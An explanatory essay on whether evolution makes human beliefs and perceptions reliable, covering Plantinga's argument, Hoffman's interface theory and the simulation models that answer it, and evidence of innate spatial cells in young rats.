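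Helpful beliefs can be false. Plantinga's example is a prehistoric man called Paul who meets a tiger. Paul thinks it is a friendly cat and wants to pet it, but he also believes that the way to pet an animal is to run away from it. Together, these false beliefs make him run, so he survives. Paul's errors could also be more systematic. If he thinks that all plants and animals are witches, his belief "that witch is dangerous" is always false, but it makes him run from tigers just as a true belief would.

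Plantinga ignores harmful beliefs as too unlikely to affect the result. He puts the probability that content makes no difference at 0.7, and the probability of reliable minds in that case at 0.2. If content does make a difference, he allows a probability of 0.9. The overall probability is then

*0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41*

He calls the idea of a real calculation laughable, but thinks other reasonable estimates would give much the same result. His own notes suggest otherwise, because if content is as likely as not to make a difference, the answer becomes 0.55, and reliable minds are more probable than unreliable ones.

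His second premise is that a low or inscrutable probability gives a naturalist a defeater for the belief that human minds are reliable. Suppose you buy a thermometer and learn that the factory's owner hates modern technology and makes at least some of the thermometers faulty. You can't say how likely yours is to work, so you would not rely on it. Plantinga then argues that anyone who has a defeater for the reliability of their mind has one for every belief it produces, including naturalism and evolution. A naturalist can't remove the doubt by testing human faculties, because the test would rely on them. Plantinga quotes the eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid, who said it would be ridiculous to settle doubts about a man's honesty by asking him.

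### A thousand beliefs

Many naturalists think that a belief's content is a physical state of the brain, in which case it does affect behaviour. Plantinga replies that this state would cause the same behaviour whether the belief was true or false. He concludes that each belief has a probability of about 0.5 of being true. For a creature with 1,000 independent beliefs, he puts the probability that at least three quarters of them are true at less than 10⁻⁵⁸.

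The figure is correct. It is the probability of getting at least 750 heads in 1,000 tosses of a fair coin. If C(1000, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* beliefs are true, then

*P = [C(1000, 750) + C(1000, 751) + … + C(1000, 1000)] / 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 6.7 × 10⁻⁵⁹*

The expected number of true beliefs is 500, with a standard deviation of about 16, so 750 is almost 16 standard deviations too high.

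However, beliefs are not independent in the way that coin tosses are. Someone with good eyesight has thousands of true beliefs about where things are, and a fault in their eyes could make many of these false together. Suppose that the 1,000 beliefs come from ten faculties, which produce 100 each, and that each faculty has an even chance of getting everything right or everything wrong. At least eight of the ten must then be right, and the probability of this is

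*(45 + 10 + 1) / 1024 ≈ 0.055*

That is about one in 18, which is still low but vastly higher than Plantinga's figure.

The assumption of even odds matters more. If each belief instead has an 80 per cent chance of being true, the probability that at least 750 of 1,000 independent beliefs are true is more than 99.9 per cent. Plantinga's tiny probability therefore adds very little to his case, which depends on whether 0.5 is the right starting probability.

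Plantinga reaches 0.5 by arguing that truth makes no difference to whether a belief is adaptive. Even if that were so, it would not follow that a belief is as likely to be true as false. A thirsty creature that picks one of eight directions at random and believes that water lies that way has one chance in eight of being right. If it can smell the water, its chances are much better. Fitelson and Sober (1998), in *Plantinga's Probability Arguments Against Evolutionary Naturalism*, point out that nobody has found a consistent rule for deriving probabilities from ignorance.

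### Does truth affect survival?

Churchland's remark seems to support Plantinga, because selection acts on what animals do and not directly on what they believe. Fitelson and Sober show what is wrong with this inference by comparing beliefs to a barometer. If we already know that a storm is coming, a low reading tells us nothing more about whether it will rain. But if we know only the reading, it is good evidence of rain. In the same way, it may be that

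*P(belief spreads | it is adaptive and true) = P(belief spreads | it is adaptive and false)*

without it being the case that

*P(belief spreads | it is true) = P(belief spreads | it is false)*

The second pair of probabilities will differ if true beliefs are adaptive more often than false ones.

An example from Boudry and Vlerick (2014), in *Natural Selection Does Care about Truth*, suggests that the truth of a belief can affect survival. A man who believes that a mushroom is not poisonous will eat it whether he is right or wrong. Plantinga is correct that the state of the man's brain causes the same movements in both cases. But if the belief is false, those movements may kill him.

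This reply assumes that a belief's content has some connection with the behaviour it causes. Plantinga denies that it must. He compares content to a ball's being a birthday present, which has nothing to do with whether the ball breaks a window. Law (2012), in *Plantinga's Evolutionary Argument Against Naturalism refuted*, answers that the concept of belief itself links content with behaviour. If a state, combined with a strong desire for water, typically makes people walk five miles south, it is quite likely to be the belief that there is water five miles to the south, and unlikely to be the belief that there is water five miles to the north. Boudry and Vlerick make a similar point about a calculator. Swapping the labels on the 3 and 4 keys does not change what each key does or represents, because both depend on the key's connections inside the machine.

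Law's link makes the story of Paul and the tiger hard to believe. A strange belief and a strange desire can cancel out once, but Paul has to act on the same beliefs in other situations. If he thinks that running away is the best way to pet an animal, he will never pet a dog. Fitelson and Sober add that selection can only choose among variants that actually occur. Zebras run from lions instead of shooting them with machine guns because no zebra ever had a machine gun, not because running works better. Plantinga would therefore have to show that some of our ancestors had beliefs as odd as Paul's.

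Paul's belief in witches is harder to dismiss. It leads to the same behaviour as our own beliefs in every situation, so selection cannot remove it, and people can believe something similar, as in animism. But Paul is right about where the tiger is, which way it is moving and what it will do if it catches him. He is mistaken about what sort of thing a tiger ultimately is, and that mistake does not affect his escape.

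Kant's categories may be more like the belief in witches than the belief about the mushroom. A hunter who thinks that every event has a cause will look for the cause of a broken branch, and so will one who thinks that nearly all events have causes. Selection could favour both over someone who never looked for causes, but it could favour one over the other only if their difference in belief affected what they did.

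### Unproven or discredited?

Even if reliable minds were improbable on Darwin's theory, we might still have good reason to believe in both. Fitelson and Sober give the example of drawing the seven of diamonds from a pack of cards. The probability was only one in 52, but someone who has checked the pack should not conclude that it was faulty. A good theory can also give a low probability to a long list of facts. If it gives each of 500 independent facts a probability of 0.99, it gives all 500 together a probability of less than 1 per cent.

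An unknown probability seems even less plausible as a defeater. Most people who accept special relativity don't know how probable it is given that birds fly, and that gives them no reason to doubt the theory. In *Conditional Probability and Defeat*, Merricks (2002) denies that a belief is defeated whenever its conditional probability is low or inscrutable.

Plantinga can reply that we check the cards with our eyes and memory, whereas we can check our minds only by using them. This is true, but the same circularity arises whenever people use reason to defend reason, whether or not it evolved. Being unable to confirm independently that a witness is honest is different from having evidence that the witness lies. Plantinga needs to show that evolution gives us evidence that our minds are unreliable.

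His two main analogies fall on different sides of this distinction. The thermometer comes from a factory where someone is sabotaging the instruments, which is positive evidence against trusting it. In the other analogy, an explorer on a distant planet finds a radio-like device that produces English sentences about matters the explorer knows nothing about. Nobody knows who built it or why, so the explorer should not trust it. But the explorer can refuse to believe the device and still rely on sight, memory and reasoning. Nobody can stop trusting all their faculties at once, because they would have to use some of them to decide to do so.

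So even if the probability is inscrutable, naturalists lack only a proof that their minds are reliable, and theists lack one too. Fitelson and Sober note that people who trust their minds because they believe an honest God designed them have to use those minds to reach that belief. Nieminen, Boudry and colleagues, in *Biblical and Theistic Arguments Against the Evolutionary Argument Against Naturalism*, add that the Bible describes God as deceiving people, and that we have no reason to suppose a God would aim to give us true beliefs. In 2020, Perry Hendricks and Tina Anderson argued that if Plantinga's reasoning worked, an extension of it would give God a defeater for all of God's own beliefs.

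Plantinga's alternative also resembles the "preformation system", so Kant's objection to implanted dispositions applies to it as well.

There is positive evidence that particular faculties are unreliable. People make predictable mistakes in some kinds of reasoning, and Fitelson and Sober think that, given evolution, we should expect people to do better on practical matters than in philosophy or theoretical science. But this doesn't discredit everything we believe. Someone who doubts that 90 per cent of human beliefs are true can still think that half of them are, and can try to find out which.

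Boudry and Vlerick accuse Plantinga of assuming that nothing built on slightly unreliable foundations can be more reliable than those foundations. Scientists use instruments, written records, mathematics and each other's criticism to correct what seems obvious. For example, people intuitively think that species have fixed essences, and biologists had to overcome this intuition to accept Darwin's theory. But such corrections can't start from nothing, because a scientist who compares a prediction with an observation has to trust perception to some extent and recognise when the two are inconsistent.

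### Nagel's version without God

The American philosopher Thomas Nagel, an atheist, thinks that this last ability is the real difficulty for evolutionary naturalism. He developed the argument in *The Last Word* (1997) and *Mind and Cosmos* (2012). He accepts that an evolutionary explanation can support our trust in perception, because we can stand back from what we see and reason about how far to believe it. But we can't stand back from reasoning in the same way. Suppose a driver thinks she is heading south in the early morning and then notices the sun rising on her right. She concludes that one of her beliefs must be false because they contradict each other. Learning that ancestors who avoided contradictions had more children would add nothing to her justification.

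Nagel concludes that an evolutionary explanation of reason is reassuring only if we already have independent grounds to trust reason, and threatening otherwise. He doesn't want to bring in God, so he suggests that nature may have a built-in tendency to produce beings capable of understanding it.

Nagel is right that the driver does not need biology to justify her inference. Frege made much the same point about the laws of logic. But selection could explain why she has a brain that can recognise contradictions, even though it is not part of her reason for giving up a belief. Likewise, a person can accept a proof because it is valid, using an ability that a teacher helped to develop. Nagel has a stronger objection when he asks why selection should have produced an ability that extends to mathematics and physics, but a lack of explanation is not evidence that the ability is unreliable. His own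 proposal, that nature tends to produce minds, has no known mechanism and would need a further tendency to make those minds correct.

Nagel also applies the argument to morality. According to Moral Apologetics' *Wielenberg on Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, Nagel compares belief in objective values to a spinning wheel not attached to anything. A Darwinian can explain why people approve of caring for their children without supposing that doing so is objectively good. Most people who accept this conclude that we should doubt objective values. Nagel is more certain of objective values than of the Darwinian explanation, so he rejects the explanation.

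### Which beliefs does selection support?

Since Plantinga published his argument, much of the debate has moved from human knowledge as a whole to particular kinds of belief. In *Evolutionary debunking arguments in three domains*, Wilkins and Griffiths begin by denying that usefulness and truth are competing explanations of what selection favours. Some frogs signal to each other by waving a hind leg. Biologists can ask whether selection favoured this signal because it is quiet or because it works beside noisy streams. It makes no sense to ask whether selection favoured it because it works beside streams or because it increases fitness, since working beside streams is how it increases fitness. Similarly, selection could favour true beliefs because their truth increases fitness.

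They also argue that the brain must do something valuable, because it makes up about 2 per cent of the body's mass but uses about 20 per cent of its oxygen. They find it hard to see what its basic function could be other than tracking truth, within the limits of an animal's resources. Churchland had already suggested another function, controlling movement. Prakash, Stephens and colleagues (2017), in *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*, go further and deny that selection favours accurate perception. The frog example shows that beliefs *could* help animals survive by being true. Showing that they do requires other evidence, which may be good for only some beliefs.

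Wilkins and Griffiths call an argument that links the truth of a kind of belief to evolutionary success a "Milvian bridge". The name comes from the Battle of the Milvian Bridge in 312, which the Roman emperor Constantine was traditionally said to have won because his Christian beliefs were true. They think such a bridge exists for everyday beliefs about physical objects and their locations. There is no direct bridge for quantum physics, since our ancestors gained nothing from being right about particles. But there is an indirect one, because scientists defend their theories with data and arguments that people can assess using their everyday faculties.

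Wilkins and Griffiths find no link between objective moral truth and evolutionary success. Darwin had suggested that if people lived like hive-bees, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. Biologists explain that moral feelings evolve because of their effects on cooperation and reproduction, whether or not those feelings are correct. Wilkins and Griffiths note that this is a problem only for those who think moral judgements describe objective facts.

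Wilkins and Griffiths think religious beliefs are more vulnerable to this objection, because most believers do intend to describe something real. Some researchers think belief in gods is a by-product of a tendency to see agents behind events, which evolved because imagining an enemy is safer than missing one. Others think religion helped groups stay together. Neither explanation requires any god to exist. Wilkins and Griffiths add that this does not prove that there is none, and that any independent reasons for belief would be as strong as before.

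Helen De Cruz, in Cognition and Culture's *Is the spell broken?*, doubts that the argument can stop at religion. She thinks that if it works against religion, it will also work against common sense, and that if culture has refined scientific ideas, it has refined religious ones too. But refinement makes a belief more reliable only if people have some chance of noticing mistakes. An engineer with a false theory of bridges may see one collapse, but it is much less clear what would reveal a false theory of the afterlife. Jonathan Jong and Aku Visala object that what matters is whether believers have evidence, and that religious believers might have some. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the origin of religious belief is enough to refute it, but the evidence then has to be good enough without support from the fact that belief comes naturally.

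Most of these writers accept that evolution gives no reason to distrust every belief at once. The psychologist Ryan McKay and the philosopher Daniel Dennett wrote in 2009 that natural selection rewards only survival, but that "the exchange rate with truth is likely to be fair in most circumstances." Vlerick and Broadbent (2015) find such defences convincing, but argue that defeating the sceptic does not justify any particular kind of belief. Supporters of each kind still have to show that the methods behind it are reliable.

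The principle that *every* event has a cause therefore needs support from something other than selection. Physics might provide that support, as it does for a theory about particles, but physicists could then also find evidence against the principle.

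## When does selection favour accurate representation?

Both sides of the dispute over truth and usefulness have argued mostly from examples. Plantinga's Paul survives the tiger because his errors cancel out, while a man who mistakes a poisonous mushroom for an edible one dies. Anyone can invent more examples of either kind, so they don't establish which kind is typical. A model makes the question more definite. The modeller has to specify what an animal can perceive, what it can do and how much each mistake harms it, and can then calculate which animals leave the most offspring.

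### False alarms

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an animal often hears a rustle, and that a predator is near on 5 per cent of these occasions. The animal has a detector that catches 90 per cent of the dangers but also raises the alarm in 20 per cent of the safe cases. Fleeing for no reason costs 1 unit of fitness, and failing to flee from a predator costs *C*. The expected losses per rustle are

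*following the detector: (0.95 × 0.2 × 1) + (0.05 × 0.1 × C) = 0.19 + 0.005C*

*always fleeing: 0.95 × 1 = 0.95*

*never fleeing: 0.05 × C = 0.05C*

If missing a danger means a loss of 20, the animal loses on average 0.29 by following its detector, 0.95 by always fleeing and 1 by never fleeing. If missing a danger means a loss of 1,000, the averages are 5.19, 0.95 and 50, so the animal does best to ignore its detector and always flee.

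The detector beats never fleeing if 0.19 + 0.005*C* is less than 0.05*C*, so *C* must be more than about 4.2. It beats always fleeing if 0.19 + 0.005*C* is less than 0.95, so *C* must be less than 152. These bounds are also the odds against danger after an alarm (0.19 to 0.045, or 4.2 to 1) and after silence (0.76 to 0.005, or 152 to 1). An animal should run whenever *C* is greater than the odds against danger. If *C* is below 4.2, it should stay even when the alarm sounds, and if *C* is above 152, it should run even when the detector is silent, so the detector doesn't affect what it should do in either case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a general formula for such cases, but it compares the detector with one fixed response at a time, so we have to apply it twice to get both bounds.

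An animal can be right more often than another and still suffer more harm. An animal that never flees is right 95 per cent of the time, because there is usually no predator. The animal with the detector is right only 80.5 per cent of the time, and about four in five of its alarms are false. Yet if a missed danger does 20 times as much harm as a false alarm, the animal that never flees suffers more than three times as much harm overall.

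Accuracy can still be useful when the stakes are high. Even if missing a danger does 1,000 units of harm, a detector with the same rate of false alarms would be worth following if it missed fewer than about 1.5 per cent of dangers. Selection could therefore favour both sharper senses and greater caution. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a "sea moss" that grows spines when it detects a chemical from predatory sea slugs. Growing spines has disadvantages, and the chemical's concentration varies, so biologists can calculate the concentration at which growing them becomes worthwhile. That threshold depends on how large the disadvantages are, but the response is useful only because the chemical varies with the danger.

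### Useful mistakes

If one kind of mistake regularly reduced our ancestors' reproductive success more than another, selection should have biased us towards the less damaging kind, even if we then make more mistakes overall. The psychologists Martie Haselton and David Buss named this idea error management theory in 2000. The psychiatrist Randolph Nesse compares such biases to a smoke detector that goes off when someone burns toast. For example, people who hear an approaching sound tend to expect its source to arrive sooner than it does, which gives them extra time to get out of the way.

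It is less clear that such biases involve false *beliefs*. Someone who throws away every wild mushroom may believe, correctly, that only a few are poisonous and that a mistake could be fatal. In the model, an animal that always flees could likewise have an accurate estimate of the danger, or no estimate.

McKay and Dennett made this distinction central to their 2009 article "The Evolution of Misbelief". They looked for false beliefs that selection had favoured because of their effects, excluding cautious policies, breakdowns, lucky accidents and by-products of otherwise useful systems. Of the candidates they considered, only positive illusions qualified. People with these illusions think too well of themselves, overestimate their control over events and are too hopeful about the future. This may help them persist or cope with illness, but the illusions exaggerate something that people otherwise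 represent fairly well. For example, a patient who overestimates her chance of recovery still knows that she is ill and where to get treatment.

*Evolving useful delusions* (2014) describes a model in which misperception has a larger effect. The simulated agents act rationally on the payoffs they perceive, which may differ from the real ones. In less competitive environments, they evolve misperceptions that make them cooperate. An agent that suddenly saw the payoffs accurately could exploit its neighbours and do better in the short term, so the delusion benefits the group more than the individual. This is possible because the result of cooperating depends on what others do, whereas the location of a cliff's edge does not depend on what anyone believes.

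### Interface theory

Donald Hoffman, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, Irvine, thinks that perception is normally in error. His interface theory holds that selection gave us perceptions that work like a computer desktop. The icons don't resemble the files they represent, and they help people use the machine because they hide its circuits. Hoffman applies this to most of Kant's list of a priori forms, writing in Edge's *What Scientific Idea Is Ready for Retirement?* (2014) that space, time, physical objects and causality are "a species-specific adaptation, not an insight." Lorenz had used the same theory of evolution to reach nearly the opposite conclusion, that these forms fit the world.

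Hoffman's evidence comes from simulated competitions in which animals take turns choosing territories. Each animal sees only a few colours, which have to represent many quantities of a resource. For one type of animal the colours follow the order of the quantities, while for the other they follow the payoffs. Quantity and payoff often differ because too much of a resource can be as bad as too little, as with oxygen, which is dangerous at both low and high concentrations. According to the abstract of Hoffman's summary, *The Interface Theory of Perception*, accurate perceptions were never fitter than equally complex ones tuned to payoffs, were usually less fit, and died out.

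A simple case shows why. Suppose a frog has to choose one of two pools in which to lay its eggs, and that every depth from 0 to 100 centimetres is equally likely. The payoff is 1 at 50 centimetres and falls evenly to 0 at both ends. If the frog can see only whether a pool is shallow or deep, with the line at 50, both labels have an average payoff of 0.5, so they are no help in choosing. Now suppose it sees only whether the depth is middling (25 to 75 centimetres) or extreme. Middling pools have an average payoff of 0.75 and extreme ones 0.25. Three times in four, at least one of the two pools is middling, so the frog earns

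*(3/4 × 0.75) + (1/4 × 0.25) = 0.625*

"Middling" correctly describes both the 30-centimetre pool and the 70-centimetre pool. The label leaves out which one is deeper, and the frog would be wrong only if it took them to be equally deep. Hoffman would still say that this frog has won by giving up the truth, since the same label now covers both depths but not those below 25 centimetres. A critic quoted by Leiter Reports (2019) objected that both strategies in Hoffman's simulations represent something accurately, one payoffs and the other resources, in a game designed to make the two diverge.

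Hoffman and his colleagues answer a similar objection in *Fact, Fiction, and Fitness* (Prakash et al., 2020). They deny that perception accurately represents even payoffs, because a rule of thumb that uses few resources is good enough if it outperforms its competitors. That is possible, but a rule of thumb for choosing pools can outperform its competitors only if it responds to something connected with the pools' depth.

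### Does fitness beat truth?

In a separate paper, Prakash and colleagues proved what they call the "Fitness-Beats-Truth" theorem. It compares two strategies for choosing between territories. An animal using the "Truth" strategy works out which state of the world most probably caused each sensation, then chooses the territory whose most probable state has the highest payoff. An animal using the "Fitness-only" strategy averages the payoffs of all the states that could have caused each sensation, weighted by their probability, and chooses the territory with the highest average.

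Suppose a certain colour of water has a 40 per cent chance of meaning a pool where no eggs will hatch, and a 30 per cent chance each of meaning one of two depths that are perfect for eggs. The Truth animal takes the pool to be the first kind and values it at 0. The Fitness-only animal values it at 0.6. If the only other pool is certain to be worth 0.5, the Truth animal chooses that one and earns less on average.

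Choosing the highest average payoff can't do worse on average than any other rule that uses the same information. The theorem adds an estimate of how often it does strictly better. If an animal has *n* possible sensory states, and we count all payoff functions and prior probabilities equally, the probability is at least

*(n − 3) / (n − 1)*

This is one third for four sensory states and 98 per cent for 101. In a large population, the Truth strategy then dies out.

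The theorem is sound, but its name is misleading. Both animals have the same senses and start with the same information about how likely each state of the world is. They differ only in how they use that information, so the result cannot tell us which senses selection would produce. *Three Dimensional Spatial Cognition* (2024), a paper about bees and bats, raises the question of whether the fitness-first animal needs truth too. In the example it does, because it has to know how probable each depth is. The Truth animal discards all of this information except its best guess. Someone who takes an umbrella because there is a 40 per cent chance of rain cares at least as much about truth as someone who leaves it at home because it will probably stay dry.

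*Fact, Fiction, and Fitness* counts payoff functions instead of comparing decisions. Among functions that reach the highest payoff somewhere, it counts how many preserve a given structure of the world, such as the order from less to more. With four depths and four possible payoffs, there are 175 such functions, and in 20 of them the payoff never falls as depth increases. With eleven of each, the proportion is about one in a million. Including payoffs that never rise only roughly doubles the proportion. As the numbers of depths and payoffs increase, the proportion approaches zero, and Prakash and colleagues conclude that selection almost certainly does not make us perceive the order accurately.

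This treats every payoff function as equally likely, including the vast majority, in which a pool 40 centimetres deep might be excellent, one of 41 deadly and one of 42 excellent again. Prakash and colleagues reply that counting every function once is the only unbiased method, and that anyone who prefers another must justify it from the logic of natural selection. Fitelson and Sober's warning against deriving probabilities from ignorance applies here too. We also know that a pool's temperature and oxygen usually change gradually with depth, so pools of similar depth tend to suit eggs about equally well. Otherwise, a frog would gain very little from seeing depth.

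### One pair of eyes, many needs

*Fact, Fiction, and Fitness* also contains the starting point for the best reply to interface theory. It stresses that payoffs depend on the animal, its condition and what it is doing. Eucalyptus leaves feed a hungry koala, do nothing for one that wants to mate, and would poison a person. The payoff from the leaves changes as a koala eats its fill, but its eyes stay the same.

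Suppose the frog also hides from herons in pools, and that the payoff for hiding is the depth in centimetres divided by 100. A frog that sees only "middling" and "extreme" now averages 0.5 for hiding, because pools with either label have an average depth of 50 centimetres. With four labels in order of depth, each covering 25 centimetres, it would still average 0.625 for its eggs. It would average about 0.656 for hiding, because it could choose the deeper pool whenever the labels differed.

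| What the frog can see | Eggs | Hiding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middling or extreme | 0.625 | 0.5 | 0.563 |
| Shallow or deep, divided at 50 cm | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.563 |
| Shallow or deep, divided at 33 cm | 0.556 | 0.611 | 0.583 |
| Four labels in order of depth | 0.625 | 0.656 | 0.641 |
| Exact depth | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |

Four labels can carry more information than two, so it would be fairer to compare schemes with the same number. If both needs arise equally often, the best scheme with two labels groups together all depths for which the two payoffs add up to more than 1, which are all depths above 33 centimetres. Dividing at 67 centimetres works equally well. The labels are therefore in order of depth, even though the calculation includes no reward for accuracy. They also separate pools that are good on average from pools that are bad on average, so they are an interface in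 Hoffman's sense.

Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022), in *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations*, tested the same idea with simulated evolution. In their simulation, a resource comes in eleven quantities, and each animal inherits a rule that assigns red or green to each quantity. They call a rule veridical if one dividing line separates the red quantities from the green ones. Each run starts with 1,000 animals that have random rules, of which only about 1 per cent are veridical. Every animal makes 100 choices. It always knows which payoffs currently apply and picks the better colour for them, but it cannot change its rule. It then reproduces in proportion to its earnings, with occasional mutations.

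With a single payoff function, a veridical rule was the most common after 1,500 generations in only 8 per cent of runs, which largely repeats Hoffman's result. The figure rose to 12 per cent with five payoff functions, more than half with 200, and 97 per cent with 2,000. Berke and colleagues drew these functions at random, so many were similar. When they used just two functions and varied their overlap, a veridical rule won in 10 per cent of runs if the two were almost identical, 91 per cent if they overlapped by half, and every run if they overlapped by only a tenth. None of these functions rose or fell steadily; functions that did would have favoured veridical rules from the start.

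Berke and colleagues conclude that people "perceive the world as it is, after all," but their simulations support a weaker claim. The simulated animals never have more than two colours, and the rules that usually win divide the eleven quantities into a group of five and a group of six. An animal with such a rule can tell accurately whether there is more or less of something, but knows nothing else about it.

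The result also depends on perception being inflexible. If an animal could see pools one way when it wanted to lay eggs and another way when it wanted to hide, it could have a separate interface for each need. Berke and colleagues think human vision doesn't work like this. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, two equal lines still look unequal to someone who has just measured them. They admit psychologists still disagree about how far people's goals affect what they see. They also accept that an animal that could perceive more dimensions than it had tasks might use a different dimension for each task, and that interface theory may be right about dung beetles.

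### Changing worlds and combined signals

Needs can also change over time. In the Psychonomic Society's *Is Interface Theory a Special Case of Q-morphs or Full-blown Solipsism?*, John Hummel objected that Hoffman's simulations fix an animal's response to each colour. He argued that if animals could learn, and the best quantity were 50 today and 75 tomorrow, those that saw quantities in order would win. In *Does Evolution Favor Accurate Perception?*, Angelucci, Fano and colleagues also argue that the model neglects changes in the environment.

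Manolo Martínez proposed another set of counterexamples in "Usefulness Drives Representations to Truth" (2019). He argued that Hoffman's reasoning works only for animals that respond to one cue at a time. Often an animal can learn what is useful only by combining cues. Suppose that warm pools are good for a frog's eggs in spring and cold pools are good in autumn, and that both seasons are equally common. An eye that signalled only how good each pool was on average would give the same signal for both, because warm and cold pools are equally good over the year. To be useful, the eye has to signal whether the pool is warm or cold, which is a fact about the pool, and the rest of the frog's brain can then combine this with the season.

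Hoffman could reply that the eye and the sense of season together form one larger interface tuned to payoffs. But that interface would contain an accurate representation of temperature. If every successful interface must contain such representations, little seems to remain of the claim that perception hides the world.

In *Between Interface and Truth*, Dalla Riva (2026) gives the most general version of this reply. He proves that if an animal represents the world in one fixed way for all its tasks, selection favours distinguishing two states when some regular task requires it. Distinctions that no task requires can disappear without reducing fitness. With a single task, selection can therefore favour Hoffman's interfaces. As tasks become more varied, animals have to preserve more distinctions, up to the limits of their capacity. Dalla Riva calls the result "ecological veridicality", meaning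 accuracy about the differences that matter to an animal's way of life.

In 2012, before these replies appeared, Hoffman and Manish Singh acknowledged that organisms might have several payoff functions, but they saw "no principled reason why" this should make perception accurate and left the question to later models. The later models do give a reason, at least for fixed senses. Hoffman has also maintained, in the Psychonomic Society's *Exploring the interface theory of perception*, that his simulations covered every possible definition of accurate perception and that none could compete with interfaces sufficiently tuned to fitness. This does not answer the objection, which is about the number of tasks, not the definition of accuracy.

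Critics have suggested that real payoff functions might come close to preserving the world's structure. In *Fact, Fiction, and Fitness*, Prakash and colleagues reply that such functions would come equally close to preserving countless structures that are not in the world, so selection would have no reason to favour the real one. This is a good answer if there is only one payoff function. But a frog may depend on the depth of the water both for laying eggs and for hiding, and there is no reason to expect the payoff functions for these two tasks to come close to preserving any of the same imaginary structures. As the number of tasks grows, fewer alternatives to the real structure will suit them all.

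*Interfacing consciousness*, a 2024 restatement of the theory by Hoffman's allies, is no more cautious than earlier versions. It concludes from the same counting argument that when someone sees an apple, the probability that there is an apple in front of them, irrespective of how they observe it, is "almost certainly zero".

### The cost of detail

The models so far have assumed that perception uses no resources. In *When Does Less Information Pay?*, Shtraukh-Adamsky, Adamsky and colleagues (2026) separate the effect of these resource demands from the effect of choosing the right distinctions. They examine every way of sorting four equally likely states, written 00, 01, 10 and 11. If the task is to name the first digit, two labels are enough, provided that one covers 00 and 01 and the other covers 10 and 11. A three-label scheme that groups 00 with 10 and gives 01 and 11 their own labels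 carries 50% more information, but gives the right answer only three-quarters of the time.

But dividing an existing label into smaller ones never lowers the best possible score, because the animal can respond to each new label as it did to the old one. For example, the frog's four labels divide up both "middling or extreme" and "shallow or deep", so a frog that has all four can do at least as well as with either pair. In 135 comparisons between a scheme and a finer division of it, the finer scheme did better in 90 and equally well in 45.

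Selection can still favour a less detailed scheme if detail requires too many resources. The frog gains about 0.057 more on average with four labels than with the best two. If the burden of the extra nerve cells outweighs that gain, selection will favour two labels. In *The evolution of lossy compression*, Marzen and DeDeo (2015) expect organisms to settle at a threshold between detailed and crude perception if their environments grow complex faster than evolution makes their brains more efficient. The resources that detail requires therefore explain why animals perceive so little of the world, but they are no general reason to expect those perceptions to be wrong.

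### From colours to categories

The models support the claim that selection will tend to favour perception that preserves the differences an animal's life depends on, if the animal uses the same senses for many purposes and similar things have similar effects. Both conditions plausibly hold for humans. The claim is close to what Lorenz and Campbell believed, but with clearer limits, and it is enough to reject Hoffman's view that accurate perceptions are bound to die out.

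The argument that selection can favour accurate representation does not extend easily to space, time and causality. Berke and colleagues assume a world in which quantities have an order, one choice comes after another, and choices have effects. Their simulations show that animals in such a world can evolve to perceive the order of quantities. The simulations could not show that our world is like this, so a Kantian could accept all these results as facts about the world as it appears to us.

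Hoffman's own models have the same limitation, which is a bigger problem for him because he wants to conclude that space, time and causality belong to the interface, and so cannot also rely on them as facts about how evolution works. Prakash and colleagues answer that they need only the abstract core of Darwin's theory (variation, selection and retention), and that this core makes no assumptions about DNA or organisms. But selection and retention still involve time and causes, as Kuhle and Kuhle pointed out about Darwin's theory as a whole.

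The argument about space in *Fact, Fiction, and Fitness* is no stronger. One of the paper's theorems concerns cyclic structures, such as compass directions, in which enough equal turns bring you back to where you started. Hardly any payoff function preserves this structure, and the paper concludes that we do not perceive it accurately. But there is no reason to expect payoffs to preserve it. For an animal that wants to go home, the payoff is high in one direction and low in all the others, and that direction changes as the animal moves. To keep track of it, the animal has to represent how its turns add up.

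The causal principle, the belief that every event has a cause, does not vary with circumstances as a perception does. In the first model, it is more like always fleeing than like following a detector. Suppose that an animal loses 1 unit by looking for a cause when there is none, and 20 units by failing to look when there is one. If only one event in twenty had a cause, animals that always looked would lose an average of 0.95 units per event, and animals that never looked would lose 1. Selection would therefore favour always looking for causes, even though 95 per cent of events had none.

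An animal that could tell, even roughly, which events were worth investigating would do better than either. With a cue as good as the detector, it would lose only 0.29. People behave more like this animal, since they rarely ask why a coin landed heads but nearly always want to know why the brakes failed.

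## Are space, objects, number and cause inborn? Evidence from newborn animals and infants

In a simulation, animals inherit whatever rules the modeller gives them. Real animals might instead learn about space, objects, number and causes from their own early experience. To find out whether they do, researchers have to test animals before they have had the relevant experience, or raise them without it.

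Human babies are poor subjects for such tests because nobody can raise them in darkness, and for months they can do little except look. *Origins of Knowledge*, a review of research on animals that can move about soon after birth, notes that it is hardly possible to establish in humans whether an early sense of number is learned. Chicks are much better subjects because they can hatch in the dark, soon walk, and imprint, becoming attached to an object they see early in life and following it as they would a hen. Researchers can therefore control everything a chick sees and then watch what it approaches. The best evidence about space comes from electrode recordings in the brains of young rats.

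### Maps before exploration

In 1978 the neuroscientists John O'Keefe and Lynn Nadel proposed that the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, holds a map of an animal's surroundings. They called it a Kantian synthetic a priori system, because they thought animals needed no experience of space to build it. *The development of spatial behaviour and the hippocampal neural representation of space* (Wills, Muessig and Cacucci, 2014) describes the cells in the hippocampus and nearby regions that seem to make up the map. A head direction cell fires when the animal's head points in one particular direction, and a place cell fires when the animal is in one particular spot. A grid cell fires in many spots, which form a regular triangular pattern across the floor and may give the animal a measure of distance.

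If O'Keefe and Nadel were right, these cells should work before a rat has explored anything. Rat pups spend their first two weeks in the nest with their eyes closed. In 2010 two teams implanted electrodes in pups at about the age when the eyes open and recorded from them as they began to explore. Rosamund Langston led one team, in Norway, and Wills, Cacucci and colleagues reported the other team's results in *Development of the Hippocampal Cognitive Map in Preweanling Rats*. Both teams found head direction cells that already worked as they do in adults. Place cells were present at 16 days but still imprecise. According to Scientific American's *Lost?*, Langston's team recorded early grid cells at 16 days, while the other team found more mature ones at 20 days.

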